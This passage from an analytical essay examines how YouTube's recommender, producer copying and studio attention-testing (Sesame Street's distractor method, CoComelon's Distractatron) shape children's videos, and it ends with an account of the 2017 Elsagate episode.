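*π*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ*β*ᵢ / Σ*r*ⱼ*β*ⱼ.

A video can do well just because it did well before, which Chen and colleagues call a "rich get richer" effect. They illustrated it with ten imaginary videos worth 1 to 10 points, and past records in which the worst video appeared ten times as often as the best. Without correction, software trained on those records would recommend the ten-point video 4.5% of the time, as often as the one-point video. Their correction gives more weight to videos that earlier versions of the software rarely chose. In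 a live test on YouTube, it nearly tripled the proportion of candidate videos from outside the most heavily recommended ones.

The correction did not significantly change watch time, but viewers watched 0.53% more videos, which Chen and colleagues took as a sign that they were enjoying themselves more. Their next change, which accounted for YouTube recommending many videos at once, raised watch time by 0.85% but lowered the number of videos viewed by 0.16%. They counted that as a better experience too. Neither number measures enjoyment directly, and if engineers can count a rise in either one as an improvement, they will often find one.

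*Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) builds on the same method to optimize whole sessions.

*Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Kumthekar, Nath and colleagues, 2019) describes a third YouTube design, which ranked videos on several competing objectives. According to an extract on the paper's Wikibase Personal data page, no single behaviour, such as clicking, rating or commenting, reflects what a video is really worth to viewers. The software therefore estimates several behaviours and combines the estimates into one score, using weights that someone has to choose.

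YouTube now emphasizes viewer satisfaction when it describes its recommender. Its help pages in 2026 give the recommender two goals, to help viewers find videos they want to watch and to maximize their long-term satisfaction. The main signals it lists include watch and search history, subscriptions, likes, dislikes and surveys that ask viewers to rate what they watched. YouTube's *Recommendations* adds that the company considers a channel's reputation and uses outside evaluators. Search Engine Journal reported in 2025 that Todd Beaupré of YouTube told an interviewer the company wants to know how viewers feel as well as what they do. YouTube doesn't publish the weights of these signals, so outsiders can't tell how much survey responses count relative to watch time.

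### When the viewer is a toddler

A two-year-old cannot fill in a survey and will select "not interested" only by accident, but the platform can still observe which thumbnails the child taps and how long each video plays. A parent could answer the survey instead, but may not have watched the video. YouTube's shift from watch time towards viewer satisfaction may therefore have done less for its youngest viewers than for adults.

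Many toddlers watch on a parent's phone, which mixes the child's and the parent's watch histories in one account. This probably affects the homepage most, because YouTube relies mainly on watch history there. Suggestions for what to play next depend mainly on the video already playing, so a child watching a Finger Family song will probably be offered something similar whatever the parent likes. Parents can keep the histories separate by creating a profile for each child in the YouTube Kids app, or by using a supervised account, where YouTube uses the child's own activity for recommendations.

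Watch time is at least some evidence of interest when a child chose the video, but when autoplay started it, the watch time may only show that nobody stopped it. *Systematic review*, a survey of research on YouTube's recommendations, describes a simulation by Stöcker and Preuss, who singled out autoplay as a route to videos unsuitable for children. They regarded this as an unintended side effect of the recommender. YouTube now turns autoplay off by default in its parent-supervised service.

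The law has also changed the signal. In 2019 YouTube agreed to pay $170 million to settle US Federal Trade Commission charges that it had collected children's data without parental consent. Since January 2020, producers worldwide have had to label children's videos "made for kids", and YouTube treats every viewer of these videos as a child, whatever their age. The videos have no comments or personalized ads, and viewers cannot save them to a playlist. YouTube's *Watching "made for kids" content* also lists autoplay on the homepage as unavailable.

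What happened to recommendations is less clear. Johnson, Lin and colleagues (2024) say in *COPPAcalypse?* that YouTube rebuilt search and recommendation for these videos to exclude personal data. The abstract of the published version states more cautiously that YouTube "limited" personalization, and mentions ads, notifications and playlists but not recommendations. In *Frequently asked questions about "made for kids"*, YouTube tells producers only that these videos are more likely to appear alongside other children's videos.

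If the software really doesn't use a child's own viewing history, it has to rely on what viewers of a given video tend to watch. It could no longer learn that one child loves diggers and another loves owls, so a format that most children like moderately would be recommended over one that a few children adore. Viewing did become more concentrated among the top children's channels after 2020, which fits this explanation. But producers lost personalized ads and subscriber notifications at the same time, and either loss could have hurt small channels more than large ones.

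The rules apply only to videos with the label, and young children watch others too. *Young Kids' YouTube Viewing Dominated by Consumerism, Ads* (Mostafavi, 2020) reports that one in four of the YouTube videos watched by children up to age 8 was intended for an older audience. Children's videos can also lack the label. In a 2025 case referred by the FTC, the US government alleged that Disney had failed to label some of its children's videos and so exposed children to targeted advertising and to autoplay that led to videos for general audiences.

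### Copying, keywords and recombined tropes

The 2020 change is also a natural experiment on the producers' half of the loop, because it cut what children's videos could earn. YouTube doesn't publish its ad prices, but one producer's ad prices fell by 73%. Johnson and colleagues followed 5,066 large American channels and compared changes in output at children's channels with those at channels the rules did not affect. Children's channels made 18% fewer videos after the change, and their views fell by 20%. In the working paper, 17.5% of children's channels released no videos in 2020, compared with 5.1% of the other channels.

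So producers respond to money, as the loop requires, but they also put less work into their videos. The share of original videos on children's channels fell by 9%, and the share with handwritten captions fell by 28%, so lower pay for children's videos evidently doesn't remove the cheaply made ones first.

Even before the change, children's channels reused their own material much more than other channels did. Johnson and colleagues searched video transcripts for passages that a channel had used in earlier videos. Across the whole sample period, they classed 62.9% of videos from children's channels as original, compared with 96.0% from channels that made nothing for children. Some of this gap is harmless, since a nursery rhyme has the same words every time. But the gap also means a producer for small children can release the same material repeatedly and still find an audience.

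Producers copy one another too. When Bridle searched for "Peppa Pig" in 2017, YouTube reported about 10.4 million results. Most results on the first page came from the official channel, but one came from an unverified channel whose videos appeared to include pirated cartoons.

Copying spreads whole formats as well as single videos. In a surprise-egg video, hands slowly unwrap chocolate or plastic eggs to reveal the toys inside. One surprise-egg channel had released 4,426 videos and collected almost 6 billion views. The Finger Family song keeps the same tune and words, while any five characters can fill the roles. Both formats offer a small surprise inside a familiar routine, which resembles the moderate complexity that Kidd and her colleagues found held infants' attention best. Nobody seems to have tested whether that is why they spread. New versions are also extremely cheap to make, which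 alone could explain why there are so many.

Producers then combine the names of popular formats and characters in their titles. Bridle quotes one that begins "Surprise Play Doh Eggs Peppa Pig Stamper Cars Pocoyo Minecraft Smurfs". A title like this can match many searches and may help the video appear beside other popular videos, but it does nothing for a toddler who can't read. Keyword stacking is therefore an exploit aimed at the software, and perhaps at a parent typing in a search, rather than a superstimulus, which has to act on the child.

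Titles can still shape the videos. Bounce Patrol, an Australian group of human performers, released about one professionally made video a week, with titles such as "Australian Animals Finger Family Song". Bridle complained that people were acting out combinations of keywords. Other channels used no actors and reassembled thousands of stock animations and soundtracks.

The "wrong heads" videos are an extreme example of recombination. In one, the heads of characters from Disney's *Aladdin* float over the wrong bodies while the Finger Family song plays. Agnes, a girl from a different film, cries when a head and body don't match and cheers when they do. The video's title begins "Wrong Heads Disney Wrong Ears Wrong Legs Kids Learn Colors". Bridle guesses that the idea began with a harmless video that made children laugh, and that other producers then mixed it with whatever else was popular.

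That seems plausible, but the channel behind this video had only 170 subscribers and very few views. A strange video that few people watched is evidence that producers were trying out strange combinations, not that children responded to them. Bridle replies that thousands of such channels add up. That may be true of the total harm, but formats that children supposedly can't resist should be among the most watched.

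### The thumbnail study

Thumbnails reach children directly because they need no reading. In *Algorithmic Content Recommendations on a Video-Sharing Platform Used by Children* (2024), Radesky, Bridgewater and colleagues studied the thumbnails of videos that YouTube recommends. The University of Michigan team chose 12 search terms popular with children aged 6 to 11, such as "Minecraft", "MrBeast" and "try not to laugh". In January 2022, a researcher entered them on a new laptop, connected to a previously unused router and logged out of YouTube, so that earlier viewing could not influence the results.

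The researcher played the first video that was not an ad, saved a picture of the 12 recommendations that appeared at the end, and used a random number to choose which one to click next. Twenty rounds for each search term produced 2,880 thumbnails. Trained students then rated each thumbnail on six features, without knowing which search or round it came from.

| Feature | Present at all | Clearly present | Change over 20 rounds |
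|---|---|---|---|
| Drama and intrigue, such as shocked faces | 91.5% | 35.8% | None found |
| Visual loudness, such as saturated colours and big text | 79.1% | 32.2% | Slight rise |
| Lavish excess, such as piles of money or toys | 44.7% | 14.8% | None found |
| Creepy, bizarre or disturbing images | 44.6% | 15.3% | None found |
| Violence, peril and pranks | 40.6% | 9.7% | None found |
| Gender stereotypes | 18.2% | 4.8% | Fall |

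The first column of figures also includes thumbnails in which a feature was mild or only implied. Violence was clear in about one thumbnail in ten.

Radesky and colleagues expected the problems to get worse as they followed the recommendations, but mostly this didn't happen. Attention-grabbing features may already have been so common at the start that they had little room to increase. Random clicks may also have hidden an effect, because they don't give the software a consistent preference to learn from, as a child who always picks the scariest picture would. The researchers considered always clicking the most eye-catching thumbnail, but so many were eye-catching that they couldn't agree on a rule for choosing one.

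The study shows that loud, dramatic thumbnails are normal among recommendations for school-age children, but it can't show that the recommender favours them, because it didn't include thumbnails of videos that YouTube did not recommend. If 79% of all gaming videos have loud thumbnails, a recommender that ignored loudness would produce the same figure. The results also don't easily apply to toddlers, since the team removed terms such as "baby shark" and looked for material unlikely to carry the children's label.

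Radesky and colleagues describe one clear case of selection. Some platforms let producers release two thumbnails for the same video and keep whichever gets more engagement. A producer who does this for every video will drift towards thumbnails that get more engagement, without needing to know why they do.

### Variation, selection and inheritance

An *evolutionary algorithm* is a program that finds good solutions to a problem by a process modelled on natural selection. It scores each candidate in a starting population, copies the high scorers with small random changes, discards the low scorers, and repeats. The programmer can score solutions this way without knowing beforehand what a good one looks like.

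Children's videos evolve in a similar way. Producers create variation by putting new characters in an old song or combining two formats. Selection comes from the recommender and ad revenue. Copying provides inheritance because it preserves the tune, plot and often most of the title.

This process differs from biological evolution in that producers don't make changes at random and can borrow from any video, while an animal inherits only from its parents. The score also keeps changing, because the recommender retrains and a video's success depends on what else is available. These differences affect how fast the process runs and what it produces, but it can still favour a feature whose effect nobody understands.

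A small calculation shows how little advantage a format needs. Suppose format A makes up 99% of uploads and format B makes up 1%, and children watch B for 10% longer. In every round, each format's share grows or shrinks in proportion to the minutes it holds. If *p* is B's share, its share in the next round is

*p*′ = 1.1*p* / (1.1*p* + 1 − *p*).

Dividing this by A's new share gives the odds of B:

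*p*′ / (1 − *p*′) = 1.1 × *p* / (1 − *p*).

So the odds grow by a factor of 1.1 each round. They start at 1 to 99, and B reaches half of uploads when 1.1ⁿ = 99, after about 48 rounds. With a 20% advantage, it takes about 25.

| Rounds | B's share if children watch it 10% longer | B's share if children watch it 20% longer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 12 | 3.1% | 8.3% |
| 24 | 9.0% | 44.5% |
| 48 | 49.5% | 98.5% |
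| 72 | 90.6% | Over 99.9% |

If each round of recommendation and imitation takes a week, a format that children watch only slightly longer than others goes from rare to half of all videos in less than a year, and hardly anyone would notice for the first few months.

The calculation doesn't include how much a video benefits the child. Suppose a video in format B does a child half as much good as one in format A. By the time B makes up half of uploads, the average video holds children for about 5% longer and does them about 25% less good. B would spread at the same speed if it did twice as much good as A. The effect on children therefore depends on whether the features that add minutes also happen to add or remove benefit.

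The update rule has the same form as the formula that Chen and colleagues gave for a recommender that ignores its own influence, with minutes watched as the reward. Correcting for that influence, as they propose, would speed up selection. In their simulation with ten videos, the corrected software learned to recommend the best video every time, however rarely that video had appeared before. When a recommender quickly finds the videos that hold children longest, producers have a stronger reason to copy them.

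The example leaves out several things that could slow or stop B's spread. One is saturation. The thousandth surprise-egg video competes with the other 999 for the same children, and if B's advantage disappears once it reaches 30% of uploads, its share will settle there. Novelty may have a similar effect, since children bored with a common format may watch a rare one for longer, which would prevent any format from taking over completely. Small children's fondness for repetition presumably weakens this effect.

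Parents also choose videos, and they can reject a format that their children would keep watching. Platforms remove some videos or stop recommending them. Videos are therefore selected for more than engagement, but parents and platforms can only act on what they notice. Most parents would notice that a cartoon is violent, but would be much less likely to notice that a song teaches slightly less than the one it replaced.

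Nobody has published the measurements needed to run this calculation on real formats. The engineers' papers show that YouTube selected for watch time, and the 2020 change shows that producers respond to revenue. But to check whether surprise-egg videos spread because children watched them for longer, a researcher would need the minutes watched per impression, which only YouTube and the producers have.

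### When quality survives competition

Economists and computer scientists have modelled competition among producers as a game in which each producer chooses what to make given what the others are making. At an *equilibrium*, no producer can do better by changing what it makes while the others keep making the same things.

Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms*, modeled producers who compete purely for exposure. Technical choices inside the recommender changed what producers made at equilibrium, and sometimes whether an equilibrium existed. When they applied the model to data on films and music, the diversity of the content depended strongly on exploration, meaning how often the recommender tried out items it was unsure about. They propose that platforms use such models before launch to check what a new recommender would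 encourage people to produce. Jagadeesan and others (2022) used another model to work out when producers specialize in different kinds of content instead of all making the same kind.

In these models, a producer's only aim is to win recommendations. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) adds the possibility that viewers dislike the content. Each producer chooses an amount of quality and an amount of gaming, the paper's term for tricks such as clickbait. Both raise engagement, but gaming costs the producer less. Viewers benefit from quality and are harmed by gaming, and they won't watch anything if they would be better off doing something else.

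That last condition gives producers a reason to offer quality. Suppose a viewer's benefit is quality minus gaming, while engagement is quality plus gaming. A producer who offers no quality can't use any gaming, because the viewer would leave. Each unit of quality allows one more unit of gaming, so producers who compete for engagement supply both. Immorlica and colleagues proved that quality and gaming tend to rise together at equilibrium and found the same pattern in Twitter data.

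The model also implies that the average quality of what people watch can fall when gaming becomes more expensive. For example, if quality costs 1 per unit and gaming is free, a producer with a budget of 12 buys 12 units of quality and adds 12 of gaming. If gaming costs 0.5 per unit, the best mix is 8 of each. Quality falls by a third because the producer was buying it partly to allow more gaming.

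In both cases, the viewer's benefit is zero, because producers still invest in quality but their gaming cancels out everything the viewer would have gained from it. This helps explain why selecting for engagement can leave viewers worse off than recommending acceptable content at random. Random recommendations give producers no reason to invest in quality, but also no reason to game. Once producers have adapted, selecting for engagement can even produce less engagement than selecting for quality would, although a platform would first need a way to measure quality.

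How far this applies to children depends on whether they leave. The model assumes that viewers can tell exactly how good a video is for them. Toddlers turn away from gibberish, so a video has to make some sense, but they can't judge whether a song is worth an hour of their time. If viewers never left, a producer in this model would put all its effort into gaming, because that is the easier way to raise engagement. The quality of videos for small children therefore depends largely on parents, who can leave on the child's behalf but see only part of what the child watches.

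*YouTube Viewing and Content Quality in Toddlers* cites a 2025 analysis by Bonus and colleagues that found educational content in only a third of the YouTube videos children watched, and most of that content was shallow. This fits the model, but it could equally be true of a platform with no recommender. Plenty of good children's television isn't educational either.

### How blind is the process?

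For the claim about superstimuli, the recommender counts as blind because its models, though elaborate, predict which videos people will watch and not why. A child who is delighted and a child who merely can't stop watching may produce the same record. The software described in these papers also can't invent a format; it can only recommend videos that somebody has uploaded.

Producers usually have ideas about what children like. A producer who adds a popular character to a song has a simple theory, and it's probably correct. YouTube encourages this by telling producers to study their audience's preferred formats and to experiment. Hunches like these make the search faster than random variation would, even when they're wrong about the cause. A producer might believe that children love the character when they are really responding to the music, and the video would still spread.

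A platform may recommend bad content even when it knows its viewers well. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (Chen, Li and Preuss, 2026) analyses a platform funded by advertising and finds that its most profitable policy includes recommending some content that viewers would be better off without, even if the platform knows everything about its viewers and producers. The exposure encourages people to keep producing, which attracts more attention later.

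A direct test would be to ask producers to predict which of their new videos will succeed. If their predictions were no better than chance, selection would account for nearly all of the success. The surprise-egg channel's 4,426 videos are only weak evidence that its producer couldn't tell in advance what would work, because when each video costs so little, even a producer with excellent judgement has reason to release thousands.

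The videos that look least planned are also not the most successful. The "wrong heads" video looks unplanned, but its channel had very few subscribers. Little Baby Bum, by contrast, had 13 billion views from 515 nursery-rhyme videos when Bridle wrote about it. A channel with so many views from so few videos is more likely to owe its success to skilled producers, or to a recommender that kept recommending the same videos.

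## Studios that test videos on children before release

Some producers test what children will watch by showing them a video before release, in a room with something else to look at. The Children's Television Workshop, the non-profit company behind *Sesame Street*, developed this method in the late 1960s. Moonbug Entertainment, the London company that owns the cartoon *CoComelon*, was using nearly the same method in 2022. The Workshop also tested whether children learned anything, which matters more than the differences between the two set-ups.

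### Eighty slides and a television

The Children's Television Workshop made *Sesame Street* to prepare children aged 3 to 5 for school, especially poor children. They watched at home, where they could wander off or switch to a cartoon, so the Workshop spent much of the 18 months before the first broadcast working out what would hold their attention. Horne (1973) describes the Workshop's "distractor method" in *Guidelines for Better Children's Television Programming*, based on his experience as a producer there.

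One child at a time sat three or four feet from a television playing a black-and-white tape of the programme. A second screen of roughly the same size, about 45 degrees to one side, showed colour slides from an eighty-slide carousel. The child could get up and move around. An observer continuously recorded when the child was looking at the television.

The researchers scored each 7.5-second interval, which makes 480 scores for an hour-long programme, and repeated the session with other children. They started the carousel at a different slide for each child so that one very attractive slide wouldn't make the same few seconds of the programme look boring to everybody. They combined the children's records into a graph and studied it with the producers to find what had caused the peaks and dips. Producers could then revise or drop the weak material.

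Horne reproduces the scores for one programme, which featured the letter V. These are some of them:

| Segment | Average attention level |
|---|---|
| Rhythmic clapping | 93 |
| Bob and children singing (two segments) | 89 and 92 |
| Susan introduces the letter V | 65 |
| Bob introduces the letter V | 58 |
| "V-Violin" cartoon, first showing | 60 |
| "V-Violin" cartoon, second showing | 96 |

The programme showed two other cartoons twice, and they also scored higher the second time, rising from 76 to 91 and from 73 to 80. That fits small children's fondness for repetition, although what came just before each cartoon may have mattered too. The scores are rough. The Workshop seldom ran tests of statistical significance, and Horne concedes most of its findings were not well validated.

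Still, clapping and singing scored much higher in the table than two adults introducing a letter, so a producer who had only this score to go on would cut the letter segment and keep the clapping.

### Testing what children understood

The Workshop had reason not to do that, because its curriculum was a list of things a child could be tested on. A goal would read "the child can recite the alphabet" rather than "the child knows the alphabet". Researchers tested children's understanding separately from their attention. They froze the picture and asked what a character would do next, or played a segment without sound and asked the child to explain what was happening.

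Children sometimes watched a sketch with interest but did not learn what it was meant to teach, a problem that attention scores alone would not reveal. In 1970 the show used comic sketches about a couple called Larry and Phyllis, played by Alan Arkin and his wife, to teach cooperation. One sketch reached an attention level of 81 in the programme about the letter V. Researchers showed three others to 26 children aged 3 to 5, who were interested and mildly amused but did not understand "cooperation", or even "working together". Many could not remember the word "cooperation". They responded most to the loud and active parts, such as tearing up photographs and beating drums. The researchers recommended that future films make the word clearer and show, at a child's level, why cooperating is the best way to solve the problem.

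A similar problem arose on *The Electric Company*, the Workshop's later show about reading. In one skit, letters came out of two people's mouths and met in the middle to form a word. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Watch and Learn*, eye-movement recordings showed that children looked at the faces and ignored the letters. The producers turned the faces into silhouettes, and the children then made the connection. Measuring how long children looked at the screen could not have revealed the problem, because the faces and letters were both on it.

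The producers, not the researchers, had the final say, and Horne writes that they often trusted their instincts over the data. They also still looked for appeal first in a segment. The learning tests gave them a reason to change a segment that children enjoyed but learned nothing from.

### What the outside evaluations found

The Workshop commissioned the Educational Testing Service (ETS) to find out whether the finished programme taught anything. For *The First Year of Sesame Street*, Ball and Bogatz (1970) tested 1,124 children before the first season and 943 of them again afterwards, at five sites from Boston to northeastern California. The researchers encouraged a randomly chosen group of the children to watch, so that enough of them would (Kaplan, 2019).

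TIME's *Television* reported that the show had earned "straight A's". ETS also suggested that television could narrow the educational gap between disadvantaged and advantaged children. Buckingham writes in *Measuring and debating effectiveness* that newspapers repeated this conclusion and other researchers later challenged it.

The main challenge came from *Sesame Street Revisited*, in which Cook, Appleton and colleagues reanalysed the ETS data. They accepted that the show had taught alphabet skills, but argued that it may have drawn more of its regular viewers from richer homes with better-educated parents. If so, the show could have taught every child who watched it and still widened the gap. Education Week (1995) adds that a re-evaluation attributed some of the gains to strong encouragement from mothers. This is a weakness of the design, because a mother who has been urged to get her child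 watching may also practise the letters with the child, and the test scores don't separate the effect of her teaching from that of the show.

Random assignment can help with the other problem, that families who watch a lot differ from families who don't. Kearney and Levine, in *Early Childhood Education by MOOC*, cite a 1974 randomized experiment by Paulson, which found that the show improved cooperation, something the Larry and Phyllis sketches had failed to teach. The evidence on lasting effects is weaker. Shalom Fisch, a former vice president of the Workshop, has said that benefits appear up to ten years later, but Kearney and Levine point out that longer-term studies compared viewers with non-viewers without accounting for why some children watched.

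*Sesame Street* probably taught children something, but how much is disputed. The dispute was possible only because the Workshop had paid someone to measure learning.

### CoComelon and the Distractatron

*CoComelon* consists mostly of brightly coloured animated songs about a toddler called JJ and his family. It grew out of an alphabet video that Jay Jeon, a director of commercials, put on YouTube in 2006. By 2020 it was the most-watched channel on the platform, with an average of 3.5 billion views a month, according to *‘CoComelon’ turns to UCLA to prove its videos aren’t addictive* (2026). Moonbug bought it that year. According to TIME, the company's general approach is to find children's shows that are already popular on YouTube, buy them, and use YouTube's data to make them even more popular. Moonbug uses the data to help choose themes and details for new episodes.

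In 2022 the New York Times reported that Moonbug also tested episodes on toddlers. *The CoComelon Conundrum*, an opinion piece in the student newspaper The Fordham Ram, gives a secondhand account of the method. A child watched *CoComelon* on a large screen while a smaller one next to it, called the Distractatron, played a loop of adults doing household tasks. An observer noted each time the child looked away from the cartoon. According to the 2026 article on *CoComelon* and UCLA, the purpose was to make the show as attention-grabbing as possible.

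It's hard to say which distraction makes the stricter test. Colour slides beside a black-and-white programme were strong competition, so even a slightly weak moment could lose the child. Household tasks sound much duller, and if they are, an episode would have to be quite boring before a child turned away, but toddlers can be fascinated by an adult sweeping a floor. With either test, a studio that keeps revising until children stop looking away is selecting for attention.

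Both versions come closer to measuring strength, the third of the four tests, than a view count does, because the child has an alternative at every moment. They are still much weaker evidence than a comparison with good ordinary programmes would be, since a cartoon that holds a child's attention better than a film of somebody doing the dishes may not be unusually strong.

Moonbug did consider learning. In *How Moonbug Uses Data and Insights to Launch New Kids' Shows*, its head of brand, Ditte Lucas, told Tubular Labs that the company worked from its own "Life Skills" chart, which breaks down cognitive, emotional and physical skills by age. It also used learning consultants. But none of these accounts describes a test of whether children had picked up any of the skills. Without such a test, a change that increased children's attention but kept them from learning the skill would look like an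 improvement.

This difference isn't simply between charities and businesses. In the 1990s, the commercial channel Nickelodeon asked Daniel Anderson, the psychologist who had studied attentional inertia, to help design preschool programmes. For *Blue's Clues*, which became a major hit, he kept cuts to a minimum so that children could put their effort into the puzzles, and the producers tested each episode three times before it aired.

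*The Great Distractor* (Bridle, 2021) describes the path from *Sesame Street* to YouTube Kids as one of "receding care and diminishing responsibility". The two distractors support a narrower claim. Moonbug scored children's attention as the Workshop had, but apparently without the separate test of learning that had limited how the Workshop could use its scores.

### The dispute over addiction

Many parents think *CoComelon* is too stimulating, or even addictive, and some call it "Cocainemelon". Its shots typically change every one to three seconds, according to The New Yorker's *Screen Grab* (2024). Viral videos show babies rushing towards the television when they hear the theme tune. The babies have evidently learned that the tune means something they like is about to start, but they might react the same way to the sound of a grandparent's car.

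*Sesame Street* once faced a similar accusation, that its fast pace shortened attention spans. The Wilson Quarterly's *Big Bad Bird?* traces the idea to a 1975 report on "hyperactive" two-year-olds, which had no comparison group. The economist Emily Oster writes that there is "simply no evidence" that *CoComelon* causes hyperactivity, and that the link between television and attention problems in general is probably due to other differences between families.

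Moonbug began its own response in 2023 by bringing in the Center for Scholars & Storytellers, a non-profit research group at UCLA. It published the four resulting principles in June 2026 (Moonbug, 2026). Its shows should help children navigate real-life moments, model positive relationships, promote learning through play, and tell inclusive stories. The practical advice for writers includes explaining a new activity in speech as well as song, avoiding tangential songs during a lesson, and having characters pause so that the child at home can answer.

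Moonbug also asked the Center whether research showed that video could be addictive for preschoolers. Yalda Uhls, who founded the Center, said its review of published studies had found no such evidence. In Variety's *Cocomelon Aims to Debunk ‘Addicting’ Concerns With Learning Principles*, she called the data on addiction and rapid cuts "fairly inconclusive". Moonbug's chief creative officer, Rich Hickey, recalled in the same article that the experts had dismissed the concern altogether, but the evidence supports only Uhls's more cautious account.

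The Center's work for Moonbug consisted mainly of interviewing more than ten members of the company's teams, reviewing the academic literature, and having an advisory council of experts assess selected episodes. The Center scored material from 0 to 2, and most of it got a 1. Uhls also recalled several cases of characters behaving unsafely, so the Center did find fault with its client. But interviews with writers and experts' notes on episodes don't measure how hard a child finds it to stop watching. A literature review can only cover existing experiments, and the best-known ones on pace and fantasy used other shows.

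A better test would randomly assign families to *CoComelon* or a good, slower programme for a few weeks. Researchers could record how often the children asked for it, what they gave up to watch it and how they reacted when a parent turned it off. Moonbug's notes from the Distractatron would also be informative, but only about where children look.

Even a convincing result on addiction would not settle the claim about superstimuli. A cartoon could hold children's attention better than good ordinary programmes, and benefit them less, without addicting any of them.

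The Center's conclusion about frequent cuts is more relevant to that claim. Uhls said that preschoolers struggle to learn as much from videos with frequent cuts, but that the cuts don't harm their attention spans. The pooled experiments on pace and executive function are consistent with the point about attention. The effect on learning is less certain, since at least one comparison of faster and slower television found no significant difference in comprehension. If Uhls is right, a studio that cuts every couple of seconds to keep children looking reduces how much they learn. Moonbug's published principles set no limit on how often a shot may change.

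They also don't add a test of learning. In *Building Learning Principles for Preschool Video*, the Center for Scholars & Storytellers says it chose the word "framework" over "curriculum" because a curriculum suggests fixed academic outcomes, while preschoolers are mostly developing socially and emotionally. That's reasonable, but studios can test social goals too, as the Workshop did with cooperation. The Center wants consultants to review at least three versions of each episode, and says this is not yet standard on every show. These reviews would not show a studio whether children were learning.

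### How much a tested studio knows

A studio that tests its videos knows more about what works than a producer who copies whatever has the most views. The copying producer has only a view count for each whole video, which depends partly on how often YouTube recommended it. The Workshop's researchers had a score for every few seconds, and they gradually compiled a list of what raised it: strong rhythm and rhyme, children on screen, characters who disagree, and characters who keep trying to do something. A producer with such a list can include those features deliberately. If *CoComelon* holds children's attention unusually well because Moonbug tested it, its success is an example of deliberate design and only weak evidence that a blind process, such as copying popular videos, can find superstimuli.

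Even with testing, optimization is still partly blind. A distractor graph shows when children looked away, but the researchers still had to guess which part of a scene was responsible. A studio could instead try different versions until children stopped looking away, which would again be blind optimization, but faster and with far fewer children.

Moonbug's testing also can't explain how *CoComelon* first became so popular, because it was already the most-watched channel on YouTube in the year Moonbug bought it. Jeon may have understood his audience very well, or he may have hit on something that worked and made more of it.

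## The Elsagate videos and what they exploited

In 2017 Reddit users gave the name "Elsagate", after Elsa from Disney's *Frozen*, to a wave of YouTube videos that put children's characters into violent, sexual or frightening scenes. The episode is the best-known evidence for the idea that selecting videos by how much they are watched leads to videos children can't resist, though a disturbing video can also collect views without appealing to children much, if the recommender shows it or a parent chooses it by mistake.

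### From costumed skits to mass removals

Channels of this kind go back to 2014, when a group of friends in Canada started Toy Monster, which acted out skits with toys and action figures. In the summer of 2015 they noticed a handful of channels on which adults dressed as superheroes, and they put on costumes themselves, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube’s Latest Bizarre Trend Has Adults Dressing Up In Spider-Man And Elsa* (2017). Their channel Webs & Tiaras, opened in March 2016, showed silent adults playing Elsa, Spider-Man and the Joker. By February 2017 it had about 4 billion views and was adding more than 100 million a week.

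Many of these skits were silly and harmless. Others, on this and rival channels, involved injections, pregnancy or faeces. Some animators made imitation cartoons that were much nastier. In one, a dentist painfully pulls out Peppa Pig's teeth.

In June 2017 a moderator of r/ElsaGate, then a tiny Reddit forum, called for more people to pay attention, and over 25,000 subscribers joined in the next few months. YouTube banned the use of children's characters in inappropriate situations that month, but with little effect, according to Ada Derana's *Inside Elsagate* (2017), a republished report from The Verge. In August YouTube said such videos could no longer earn advertising money.

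The story reached a wide public in November. The New York Times reported on the 4th that disturbing videos were getting through the filters of the YouTube Kids app, and Bridle's essay followed two days later. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* recounts that YouTube at first called such videos "the extreme needle in the haystack". Advertisers began to leave. By 27 November YouTube said it had closed more than 270 accounts, removed over 150,000 videos, turned off comments on more than 625,000 and taken ads off nearly 2 million. In December it promised to have more than 10,000 people reviewing content in 2018, according to *YouTube Is Hiring Hundreds of People to Help it Fix its Child-Exploitation* (Chan, 2017).

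These totals are a poor guide to the size of Elsagate because YouTube was dealing with three problems at once: the character videos, videos of real children in distress, and sexual comments under innocent videos of children. The largest channel it closed, Toy Freaks, was in the second group. It had about 8.5 million subscribers and often showed a father's two daughters frightened or crying. Authorities investigated the father but brought no charges.

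The problem continued in a different form after the removals. In 2021 Wired found dozens of grotesque animations aimed at fans of the games *Minecraft* and *Among Us*. They were on YouTube's main site but not in YouTube Kids, and often only the thumbnail was shocking.

### Who made them

Reporters traced some of the channels to human producers. The New York Times linked Super Zeus TV, a channel of counterfeit cartoons, to a website registered in Ho Chi Minh City. A man who worked for the site said his partners had a team of about 100 people producing the videos. The Quebec outlet Tabloïd tracked Toy Monster to the south shore of Quebec City and found identical videos on many channels that the same people apparently ran. The group refused an interview, but one member, Eric, had already told Tubefilter that no larger company was behind the channels and that he and his friends now made videos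 full-time.

Davey Orgill, who ran a Christian family channel with his wife, gave a clear account of how the format spread. He came across the superhero videos, was astonished by their view counts, and ordered costumes. Three weeks later, the couple's new channel was getting 20 million views in 48 hours.

Software helped producers make the videos, but mostly in ordinary ways. Reddit users concluded that many of the cartoons were made with CrazyTalk Animator, a commercial program, and Boing Boing's *#Elsagate* (2017) presents that identification as credible. The Register's *Better filters won't cure this* (2017) quotes an explanation that children's videos are one of the few ways to make money from 3D animation, because audiences accept a lower standard and a producer can reuse the same character models and recorded movements indefinitely.

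This weakens the idea that machines made the Elsagate videos. No software in 2017 could have produced them from scratch, though AI systems later did this for other children's videos. Smaller channels may still have relied heavily on automation. Reporters can most easily trace channels that are large or show performers on camera, so the known producers are not a representative sample.

Human producers can still take part in a blind process. Eric's group and the Orgills both copied a format because it was getting views. Orgill's theory was that the videos put together "all the things that kids like", such as giant candy, squirt guns, Spider-Man and Elsa. That is enough to make a popular skit, but it doesn't explain which of those things matter or why a skit should include an injection.

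### Bridle's argument about the system

Bridle was less sure than many readers about the role of machines. Bridle's November 2017 essay refers to "the impossibility of determining the degree of automation", but it also treats the nonsensical title of the "wrong heads" video as proof of automation. A person copying popular search terms could write the same title. Bridle later expanded the essay into a chapter of *New Dark Age*, which suggests the makers could be a small studio short of work, a sweatshop, or a crude program left running.

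The uncertainty is part of Bridle's argument, which is roughly as follows. Television channels and film studios check what they release, so parents learn to trust a name like Peppa Pig. YouTube displays official and unofficial videos in almost the same way, which separates the name from the organization that earned the trust. Producers earn money from views, which they can get by combining popular names and formats. Some of the results will frighten children even if no producer intends it. The company that built this system and profits from it is therefore responsible for the resulting videos, whoever made them.

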